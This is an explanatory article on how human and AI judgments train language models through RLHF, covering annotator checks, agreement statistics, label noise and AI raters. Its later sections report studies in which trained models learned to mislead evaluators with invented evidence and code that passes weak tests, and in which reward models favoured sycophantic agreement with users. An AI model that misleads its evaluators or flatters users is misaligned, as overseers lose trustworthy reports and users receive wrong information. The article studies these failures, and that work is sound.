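# Layered human oversight of AI training: annotators, expert review and accountability for errors

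## How human judgments train a model, and why the checking is done in layers

A large language model, the AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it further, partly on people's judgments of its outputs. Annotators, people paid to rate, compare, correct or write model outputs, handle ordinary cases in bulk. AI raters, which are language models that judge outputs in place of people, extend that work. Specialists such as doctors or lawyers take hard or sensitive cases, and company staff decide what to train on and what to release. Each group's work forms a layer, meaning a stage of checking with its own reviewers, information and power to change the result.

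Suppose a user writes that she has taken an antidepressant for two years, feels well and wants to stop. The model produces two answers. Answer A is warm and practical, with a timetable for cutting the dose to nothing over two weeks. Answer B is shorter. It says that stopping suddenly is a bad idea, that the right pace depends on the drug, the dose and the length of treatment, and that she should plan the reduction with whoever prescribed it. An annotator with no medical training may well choose A, since it gives the user what she asked for. An AI rater working from a list of criteria could choose either, depending on whether the list covers the speed of tapering. A pharmacist would notice that the timetable is a guess, because the user never named her drug or her dose. The person who approves the finished model will probably never see this exchange, only an average score over many medical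 conversations.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after the text-prediction stage. Before it, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an untuned Llama model that had to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced George W. Bush and then ran on into gambling legislation and calendar trivia. Developers therefore begin by training the model on example conversations until it responds as an assistant would. Human judgment of its responses then enters as follows:

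1. The developer picks a prompt, here the question about the antidepressant.
2. The model generates two or more candidate responses, such as A and B.
3. An annotator reads them and records which is better. That record is a comparison.
4. The developer uses many thousands of comparisons to train a reward model, usually a second language model, which gives any response a single number as its score.
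5. The original model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that annotators compare answers instead of scoring them because their scores are inconsistent, and that the reward model reduces the amount of human input needed. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier for both people and models than writing a good one.

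A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the comparisons to the scores. Write *d* for the reward of A minus the reward of B. The probability that a person prefers A is then the logistic function of *d*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, state that the difference in reward between responses A and B is the log odds that a person will prefer A to B. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is 0.99, so the reward gap is about 1. A gap of 0 means that 50% prefer A, and a gap of 2 means that 88% do. Adding ten points to every reward would not change these predictions, so a reward of 4 is neither good nor bad by itself.

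Training fits the scores by penalising the reward model for each comparison it predicts badly. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. It is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point below. Training makes small adjustments to the model to reduce the total penalty over the whole dataset.

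Training works the same way whether or not the 73 annotators were right. If they preferred A for its confident timetable, the reward model will tend to score confident timetables higher, and reinforcement learning will make them more common. Even careful labels have a similar problem because, as Lambert points out, the chosen response is only the best of those offered, and all of them may be wrong.

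Step 5 also runs without people. The prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels, so a fault in the reward model could pass into the trained model without anyone reading the responses that showed it. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising hard against it produces responses that score well but are not good. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but the quality of the comparisons is no less important there.

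### Where the method came from, and what people still supply

The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. They judged less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which nobody had an obvious scoring rule. The researchers compared their reward to the Elo rating in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the probability that one will beat the other. They also allowed for bad labels by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is.

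Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, whose training recipe ChatGPT largely followed. They hired about 40 contractors. The training data consisted of about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers, 33,000 with rankings, and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, giving 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Evaluators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

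The human judgments behind that result were rather noisy. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the people whose judgments they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and other people's choices with 69.6% accuracy.

Much of the training signal now comes from sources other than human judgments. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and supply the reward. For open-ended requests, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria against which an AI rater scores the response. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts. Its criteria range from a hard rule that there be exactly five artifacts to a general principle about clear organisation. Models also write most of the example answers that people used to write.

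According to Lambert, people still do the work at the limits of what models can do. They write prompts and the hardest tasks, and they set the correct answers for tests. Academic studies find that AI-made preference comparisons train models about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Training on tasks with checkable answers has not removed the need for preferences. DeepSeek's R1, the model that made such training famous, went through a final round that combined checkable tasks with ordinary preference reward models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used a new dataset of human-annotated comparisons to train both conventional reward models and a newer kind that writes a critique before giving a score.

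The workforce remains large. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, put OpenAI's contractors at "thousands and thousands" and reported that several had lost their jobs for having an AI do the work. A companion article, Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to describe one such project. Contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. They don't see a username, but they sometimes see a summary of the person's past use of the chatbot. Their instructions tell them to escalate tasks with potential safety concerns or personal information, and the antidepressant question could involve both.

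### Why there are layers, and what each can do

A model's designers don't have the time or resources to judge every case, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes one role of annotators as extending the designers' judgment to the remaining cases. Annotators in this role should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them freely. In a second role, annotators provide evidence about facts, so their credentials matter. The antidepressant case involves both roles. The company decides how warm the answer should be, but the safety of a two-week taper is a medical question, on which neither the company's taste nor the majority opinion of lay annotators is strong evidence. Coyne recommends splitting annotation along these lines, so that different people can judge different aspects of one response.

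Cost is another reason to check in layers. As of 2026, Lambert puts the price of a single human preference label at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI label at less than one cent. The preference stage of Tülu 3, a model with a fully published recipe, used about a million pairs. At those prices, labeling them all would cost at least $1 million with humans and less than $10,000 with AI. Pharmacists cost even more, and few are available to hire.

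Most cases do not seem to need human judgment. Lambert cites research in which the best results came from sending a set of difficult items to people and leaving the rest to AI feedback, though he adds that no study has settled the right balance across a wide range of tasks. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Noise averages out over many labels, but bias does not. An AI rater that overrates neat timetables, for example, would repeat that error across a million labels. This supports partial trust, in which the model's judgment stands for some cases while people check the rest, along with a sample of those the model handled. Lambert's rule is rough, since people also share biases, such as a liking for flattery.

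| Layer | What its reviewers see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | One prompt, a few responses, written guidelines | The label on that case, or who judges it next |
| AI raters | The same text, often with a rubric or a set of principles | Labels in very large numbers, or the reward itself during training |
| Expert reviewers | Selected hard or sensitive cases, sometimes with earlier verdicts | The label, the model answer, sometimes the guideline or rubric |
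| Company decision-makers | Averages, test results, samples, reports from below | Who annotates, the instructions, the checks, how to combine judgments, what to train on, whether to release |

The layer in the last row has the most power and the least contact with individual conversations, so corrections take several steps to reach it. A pharmacist who overturns the label on the antidepressant case has fixed one comparison among many thousands, and the trained model will hardly change. Her objection starts to matter when someone, usually in another layer, turns it into a guideline, a rubric item or a batch of relabelled cases.

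### Measuring whether reviewers agree

Few of these judgments have a known right answer, so developers rely heavily on inter-rater agreement, the extent to which reviewers judge the same case alike. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the number of matching judgments divided by the number of cases. This differs from the size of the majority. If 73% of annotators prefer answer A, two annotators picked at random will agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

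Percentage agreement takes no account of luck. Two reviewers who both call nearly everything safe will agree on nearly everything, even if neither has read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each reviewer uses each label, and divides by the most that could have remained:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

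A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance has the largest effect when one label is rare. In the table below, two reviewers each mark the same 100 responses as safe or unsafe.

| | Unsafe responses rare | Unsafe responses common |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "unsafe" | 1 | 45 |
| Only the first marks "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second marks "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
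| Both mark "safe" | 89 | 45 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.80 |

In the case where unsafe responses are rare, each reviewer marks 6 responses unsafe and 94 safe. Chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.887, so even skilled reviewers can agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *A Phenomenal Person and Doctor*, a study of thank-you letters to medical staff, two raters agreed on 90% to 100% of judgments in every category, yet kappa was 0.67 because a couple of the categories hardly ever occurred. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* reports a more extreme case, in which one pair of raters diagnosing dependent personality disorder had a kappa of 0 but scored 0.89 on Gwet's AC1. AC1 is an alternative to kappa that estimates chance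 agreement differently and stays close to percentage agreement.

AC1 for the rare column above would also be 0.89. Which measure to trust depends on the task. For finding unsafe responses, the low kappa is the better guide, because the reviewers agreed on only one of the 11 responses that at least one of them flagged. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) suggest reporting two or more measures and warn against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms.

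For scores on a scale, such as quality from 1 to 7, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between reviewers or random error. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and different versions can give quite different values for the same data. An ICC can describe the reliability of a single reviewer or of several reviewers' average score. If one reviewer's ICC is 0.50, the mean of three similar reviewers has an ICC of 0.75. An ICC can also measure either consistency or absolute agreement. If one reviewer gives three responses 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter colleague gives them 2, 3 and 4, the ICC for consistency is 1 because they rank the responses identically and differ by a constant amount, but the ICC for absolute agreement is only 0.67. The right version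 also depends on whether the same reviewers scored every item, and whether they are treated as a sample from a larger pool or as the only reviewers of interest. Geijer and colleagues warn that nobody can interpret an ICC without knowing these choices.

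## Annotators' ratings: how they are collected and checked, and how they go wrong

AI companies publish little about annotators' daily work, and the fullest recent account relies on leaked material. Cox obtained instruction guides, Slack messages and real prompts from OpenAI's Project Lily, in which contractors summarise a ChatGPT user's request before they rate and critique the responses. They pick each task from a dashboard, and some tasks include the user's whole conversation with the chatbot. The summary probably also helps reviewers check the ratings. If a contractor mistook a question about antidepressants for a plea for sympathy, the reviewer could see from the summary why the scores came out as they did.

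One guide describes an excellent response as accurate, helpful and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors on the project also push ChatGPT to flatter less and to stop presenting itself as a person. These aims conflict on the antidepressant question, where a contractor without medical training can judge which answer is warmer but can only guess which is accurate. The rule on escalating safety concerns helps only if the contractor notices the concern, and one who finds the two-week timetable sensible will not escalate it.

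OpenAI first runs conversations through a model that removes identifying details, and the contractor is the second check for personal information. OpenAI acknowledges that the model misses some details. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

### Qualification tests and gold items

Checking this work is hard because most comparisons have no agreed right answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that companies can't judge annotators by the finished model either, because training mixes data from many sources, human and AI.

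The easiest checks come before the work starts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) recruited annotators on Prolific, an online marketplace for paid study participants, and required an approval rating of 95% to 100% from earlier jobs, some college education and English as a first language. It then tested them on four items that had very high agreement in an earlier round.

Larger projects add a training phase. For the preference dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests. Annotators worked in queues of 500 people from one country and language, and a queue could start real work only after its members had together passed at least 85% of their tests. This standard is loose for individuals, because a queue would qualify if 425 people passed every test and 75 failed every test. The researchers later asked for a written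 reason with 28% of the annotations, and removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks.

The usual way to check annotators during the work is to mix in gold items, which are test cases with answers fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who pays attention to some cases and clicks at random on the rest. If 95% of careful people get a gold item right, an annotator who always pays attention scores 95% on such items, and one who pays attention 60% of the time scores 77% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%). If careful people split evenly on the item, both annotators score 50%, so gold items need near-certain answers. They also need to look like ordinary tasks, since an annotator who spots the tests can concentrate on those and be careless with the rest.

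A test with more gold items distinguishes careful annotators from inattentive ones more reliably. With a pass mark of 85% and ten gold items, the annotator who pays attention 60% of the time passes in 29% of attempts, while the careful one fails in 9%. With 100 items, the inattentive annotator passes in only about 3% of attempts, and the careful one almost never fails. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens of items and about a hundred, partly because annotators can game a small set more easily.

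Their main theoretical result is less encouraging. As the test gets longer, the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items, so going from 25 items to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. The variance would shrink exponentially if annotators' effort never changed. But if a longer test makes the bonus nearly certain at their current level of effort, they have an incentive to ease off until they are only just above the pass mark, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

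To find suitable gold items, Liu and colleagues selected the pairs on which a reward model's confidence was highest. In most of the six datasets, the model's choice on the top 10% of pairs matched the human label more than 90% of the time. They then tested these disguised gold items on 90 Prolific annotators, alongside a common survey check in which the question states which option to select. For each type of check, they compared accuracy on ordinary items between annotators who got every check right and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger with the gold items, so they were better at identifying good annotators.

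Choosing gold items by past agreement or by a reward model's certainty favours cases on which people already agree. These items catch annotators who aren't reading, but they can't catch a mistake that most annotators share. If 95 of 100 lay annotators preferred the confident tapering timetable, the pair could enter the gold set with the wrong answer marked correct, and a pharmacist would lose a point for choosing the right one.

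### Second reviewers and the search for AI-written work

OpenAI's projects also have second reviewers, contractors who check other contractors' work. Part of their job is to catch people who let a chatbot do the rating. When someone does this, the company pays human rates for a chatbot's label, and the chatbot's biases enter the layer that was supposed to provide an independent human view. If an AI rater later makes the same mistake, the "human" label will seem to confirm the AI's rating.

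Under the written rules that Cox obtained, reviewers must spot annotators' AI use themselves, without GPTZero or any other detector, because OpenAI's contractors cannot rely on such tools. Reviewers may not use AI either, even Grammarly or machine translation. Typical signs of AI use are repeated words, chatbot-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and very fast work, but reviewers should judge the overall pattern rather than a single sign. They must not tell the annotator their reasons, since people who know the signs can hide them better.

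One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and that it is the surest way to lose the job. Reviewers post examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI-generated, and the contractor said they usually are. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had "needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

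These accounts show that it happens but not how often. The nearest figures concern online research participants. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from online workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that newer researchers miss some of it. The 44 mostly relied on the same signs as OpenAI's reviewers. An AI-like style was cited by 28 and implausible speed by 28, while only five used detection software.

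Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, logged keystrokes and pasting by 250 survey participants in the summer of 2025. They flagged fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific for AI use, and more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a rival marketplace. All participants had approval ratings above 98%, so filtering on past approval didn't separate the two groups. Standard attention checks don't help much either, since chatbots pass them easily. Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used AI, and survey participants earning $1.25 are a different workforce from Mercor's contractors. Still, their work is a reason to doubt the reviewers' confidence. They cite research in which people recognised AI-written text only slightly better than chance. When the answer in a Slack channel is usually yes, reviewers may be catching a lot of cheats, or accusing some honest people.

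When annotators write critiques, reviewers can examine the text for signs of AI use. A choice between two responses leaves little evidence besides the time it took, so AI use must be even harder to detect in simple comparisons.

### Short timers and changing guidelines

In September 2025 the *Guardian* published an investigation by Varsha Bansal into the people who rate Google's AI products. The sociologist Casilli (2025) reproduced it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies Google with raters. One said that her time limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more.

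Another worker, who had less than a week of training, was told at first that quality mattered more than quantity. Two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Her tasks included entering chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, although she was not an expert on the subject. In December 2024 Google stopped letting contractors on Gemini, its chatbot, skip prompts outside their expertise, and instead required them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

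The raters also said that guidelines changed too quickly to apply consistently. Under new rules in April 2025, a response that repeated a user's hate speech no longer counted as a safety violation, provided the model had not produced the hate speech itself. A rater following the old rules would have marked the same response unsafe. A reward model trained on ratings from before and after the change would learn from contradictory labels, even though every rater had followed instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this kind of drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. For example, giving raters the same test case every few weeks would show when their ratings started to change.

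Google disputed the importance of this. It told the *Guardian* that raters' scores are one of many inputs that help measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a rushed rating distorts Google's measurements of its products but doesn't train the fault into them. Distorted measurements are still a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to release a product.

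Workers at other contractors have similar complaints. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. Of the respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those given an estimated time per task thought it was often too short for accurate work. The union campaigns for these workers and the sample is small, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

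Time pressure causes systematic errors in annotators' ratings as well as careless slips. An annotator in a hurry can take in a response's tone, length and layout but has no time to look up a citation or check a dose, so hurried annotators tend to miss the same errors and reward the same surface features.

### Careless and deliberately wrong ratings

A contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox about trying to sabotage the training by choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. That doubt is partly justified, because one rater among hundreds supplies only a small share of the ratings.

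Take a pair of responses in which 90% of people, reading carefully, would prefer the first. The reward gap that fits this preference is the natural logarithm of 90/10, or about 2.2. Now suppose that 20% of the labels get flipped at random. The first response keeps 80% of its own votes and gains 20% of the other's:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

So 74% of the labels favour it, and the learned gap is the logarithm of 74/26, or about 1.0. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

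| Labels flipped | Labels favouring the better response | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.7 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

It takes a lot of bad annotators to flip 20% of labels. Someone who clicks at random still matches their own careful judgment half the time, so 40% of annotators would have to do it. A saboteur who reverses every label does twice as much damage, but one among 200 annotators would only reduce the gap from 2.20 to 2.15. This is less reassuring where each pair gets a single label, because the saboteur alone then decides the pairs they rate.

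More labels fix most of this. With 20% of labels flipped, one label picks the better response 74% of the time, the majority of three 83%, and the majority of eleven 96%. A reward model benefits similarly from seeing many similar pairs. Extra labels don't restore the size of the gap, which stays at about 1.0 however many the developer collects. To restore it, the developer needs to know the error rate, which can be estimated from gold items. With a 20% error rate, (0.74 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) recovers the original 0.90.

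A shared bias behaves differently, because collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In the antidepressant case, 73 of 100 annotators preferred the confident timetable, so a single label is wrong 73% of the time and the majority of eleven is wrong 95% of the time. The labels alone can't reveal the bias, since a 73% majority looks the same whether the preferred answer is good or bad. Detecting it takes outside information, such as a pharmacist's opinion.

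Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested random errors on real reward models by flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public dataset. The average reward gap halved at 16% flipped labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% for one with 2 billion. For the pair above, the formula puts that point at 19%. Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, which is how often they pick the response that people chose, and this hardly changed. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point, so a developer tracking accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

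It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, the smaller model reversed its preference on 23% of cases if the flips were on the clearest pairs, and on 40% if they were on the closest. Real mistakes probably cluster on close pairs, so the table's results, which assume evenly spread errors, may be optimistic. With half the labels flipped, the data no longer contained any information about quality, but the scores still tended to rise with the length of the response.

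### Preferences formed on the spot

An annotator who reads carefully and follows every rule can still have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often answer questions they have no view on, or form a view from whatever the wording brings to mind. They looked for signs of this in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where some annotators had scored the same or a very similar item twice. An annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of these cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

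One annotator saw the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to imagine anyone having a considered preference about that greeting. Another annotator gave a harmfulness rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators also rated content as less harmful, by about 13 points. Averaging the ratings would not remove this pattern. When the researchers dropped the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

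Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. They also argue that a better statistical model of noise wouldn't solve the problem, because different failures need different treatment. A rating with no preference behind it should be discarded, while one that depends on the wording calls for a better question.

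The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers sorted PRISM's inconsistencies into types from 44 cases, and the PluriHarms wording test used only seven pairs of prompts. Both datasets consist of scores, and developers moved to comparisons partly because people's scores are unstable. A changed verdict also doesn't show which verdict was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

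Comparisons have a related weakness, as Wu showed in an experiment with 50 Prolific participants. Participants chose the better response from each pair of AI responses and then explained their choice. Four times per participant, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant, who was comparing answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

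The page showed only one response at a time, so part of the result may be due to poor memory for unfamiliar text. Annotation companies also do not swap answers in this way. The experiment casts more doubt on a common check, which is to ask annotators for a written reason for their choice. Explanations of swapped choices were as long as explanations of real ones and took as long to write. A fluent reason is therefore evidence that the annotator read the response, but weak evidence of why they preferred it.

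### Wrong beliefs about what the model can do

The right action can depend on who will carry it out. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. An annotator who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may go off the cliff if it drives less than perfectly. An annotator who underestimates the car teaches it to take the longer road even though it could have driven the short one safely.

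In the simplest case Dandekar and colleagues consider, a safe move earns nothing, and a risky one leads to a position from which the agent either wins or loses. If the agent would lose more than half the time from there, the annotator should prefer the safe move, even though a perfect agent would always win. The ideal annotator therefore judges moves by what the agent will be able to do after training. In simulations, beliefs close to this ideal generally gave the best results. The researchers also ran a study in which they changed people's preferences by priming them with different beliefs about the agent.

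The theory concerns agents that move through an environment, and extending it to chatbots is guesswork. If it does apply to them, an annotator who assumes that the model consulted a prescribing guide will trust a precise tapering timetable. Training on that choice rewards precise timetables whether or not the model can look anything up. Annotators are poorly placed to correct such beliefs. One of the Google raters in the article that Casilli reproduced said they typically received as little information as possible and had no idea how their work would be used.

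### Liking for length, confidence and agreement

Some preferences are so common among annotators that they amount to a shared bias. The first error that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists is a preference for longer answers, which look more helpful, and it suggests evaluations that control for length. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite studies in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, long or sycophantic (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy).

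Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when annotators' liking for agreement ends up in the reward. For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, they pair responses that agree with responses that correct it and average, across all pairs, the log odds that people prefer the agreeing response. If the average is positive, the reward model will on average score agreement above correction. Their proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that fits people's preferences exactly, so too few labels cannot be the cause of the bias.

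Because the rule averages log odds and not votes, strong preferences count for more, and a few cases in which annotators firmly reject flattery can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. Suppose annotators favour the agreeing response by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten. Those pairs contribute 0.41 each, or 3.65 in all. In the tenth pair, agreement is so plainly dangerous that only 2% prefer it, which contributes −3.89. The total is slightly negative, so the reward favours correction even though most annotators preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

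Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions with a user's mistaken hint added. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the hint and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Next, the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and more truthful on the others.

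They propose a penalty for responses that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. They derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it, and using it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. They also suspect that the bias is worst when people rate responses to their own prompts, since people like to see their beliefs confirmed. If so, users' thumbs-up clicks, which fed into OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, would be especially prone to it.

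### When training on approval makes errors harder to see

A model learns from its annotators' weaknesses, and Wen and colleagues asked whether training also makes the annotators' job harder. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten. Participants earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced an output.

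For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against two rewards. One came from human judgments of similar arguments, and the other from users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. In all three set-ups, human approval rose substantially, but correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
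|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained reading model had become better at inventing plausible evidence and at keeping its argument consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the dataset's own tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator's tests caught a fault only in the untrained model's program. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because readers used their full three minutes on both models and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained one (558 seconds against 540).

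When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. Shapira and colleagues later showed how optimisation magnifies a feature that people overvalue, which is consistent with this explanation.

The experiment is a limited guide to current systems. The models had about 7 billion parameters and were far from the best available even in 2024. The programming reward replaced human judgment with an automatic check of whether the program passed the two simplest tests, although this check agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as they agreed with one another's. Wen and colleagues didn't test evaluators with more skill or much more time. Their result still raises a problem for layered checking. A manager who used human approval to measure progress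 would have seen a gain of up to 14 points in models that had hardly improved, and a second reviewer with the same ten minutes would probably have missed the same bugs.

### When imperfect annotators are good enough

Training on human ratings works despite these problems. InstructGPT was trained on ratings from contractors who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, released in 2022, Bai and colleagues used a varied group of online workers and fairly light filtering. Wu puts the agreement between the company's researchers and these annotators at only 63%. The resulting models were still more helpful and less harmful than the ones they started from.

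The table of flipped labels shows how this can happen. If the researchers were always right, labels that matched them 63% of the time would still give a reward gap of about 0.5 in the right direction, which is enough to learn from over tens of thousands of comparisons. Diversity among annotators also helps, because opposite biases, such as liking and disliking bullet points, roughly cancel out. A group of 500 people with the same training, timer and guidelines may all lean the same way. Heavy filtering can do harm if it removes people for disagreeing with the majority, because some of them will be right. Checking whether annotators give the same answer when an item is repeated avoids this problem.

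The reply holds when one response is clearly better, annotators can see why, and their mistakes don't all lean the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ordinary comparisons meet these conditions. The reply is weaker for close pairs, which become more common as models improve and both answers look good. It fails when the difference depends on something annotators cannot check in the time they have. For example, a thousand varied and honest lay annotators could teach a model to write more clearly about antidepressants, but not how fast to reduce the dose.

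## Using a model as a rater: how far its judgment can be trusted

An AI rater costs a small fraction of what a person costs, doesn't tire, and was probably trained on more text about antidepressants than most lay annotators have read. Its judgments can still be wrong, and a developer who buys a million of them needs to know how often and on which kinds of case.

### Labeling, grading and pointing out flaws

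A model can help check responses in three ways. It can label in place of a person, by reading answers A and B about the antidepressant and recording which is better. It can grade responses against a rubric that people wrote. For example, a pharmacist might decide once that a good answer must ask for the drug and the dose, and the model then applies that criterion to every response. Or it can point out a flaw, such as a timetable that assumes a dose the user never gave, and leave the verdict to a person.

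All three have roots in work from 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, had a model use them to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of responses against the principles, and its choices replaced human labels about harm, while people still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. OpenAI later applied the idea to code, where the critic model found real bugs but also reported some that didn't exist.

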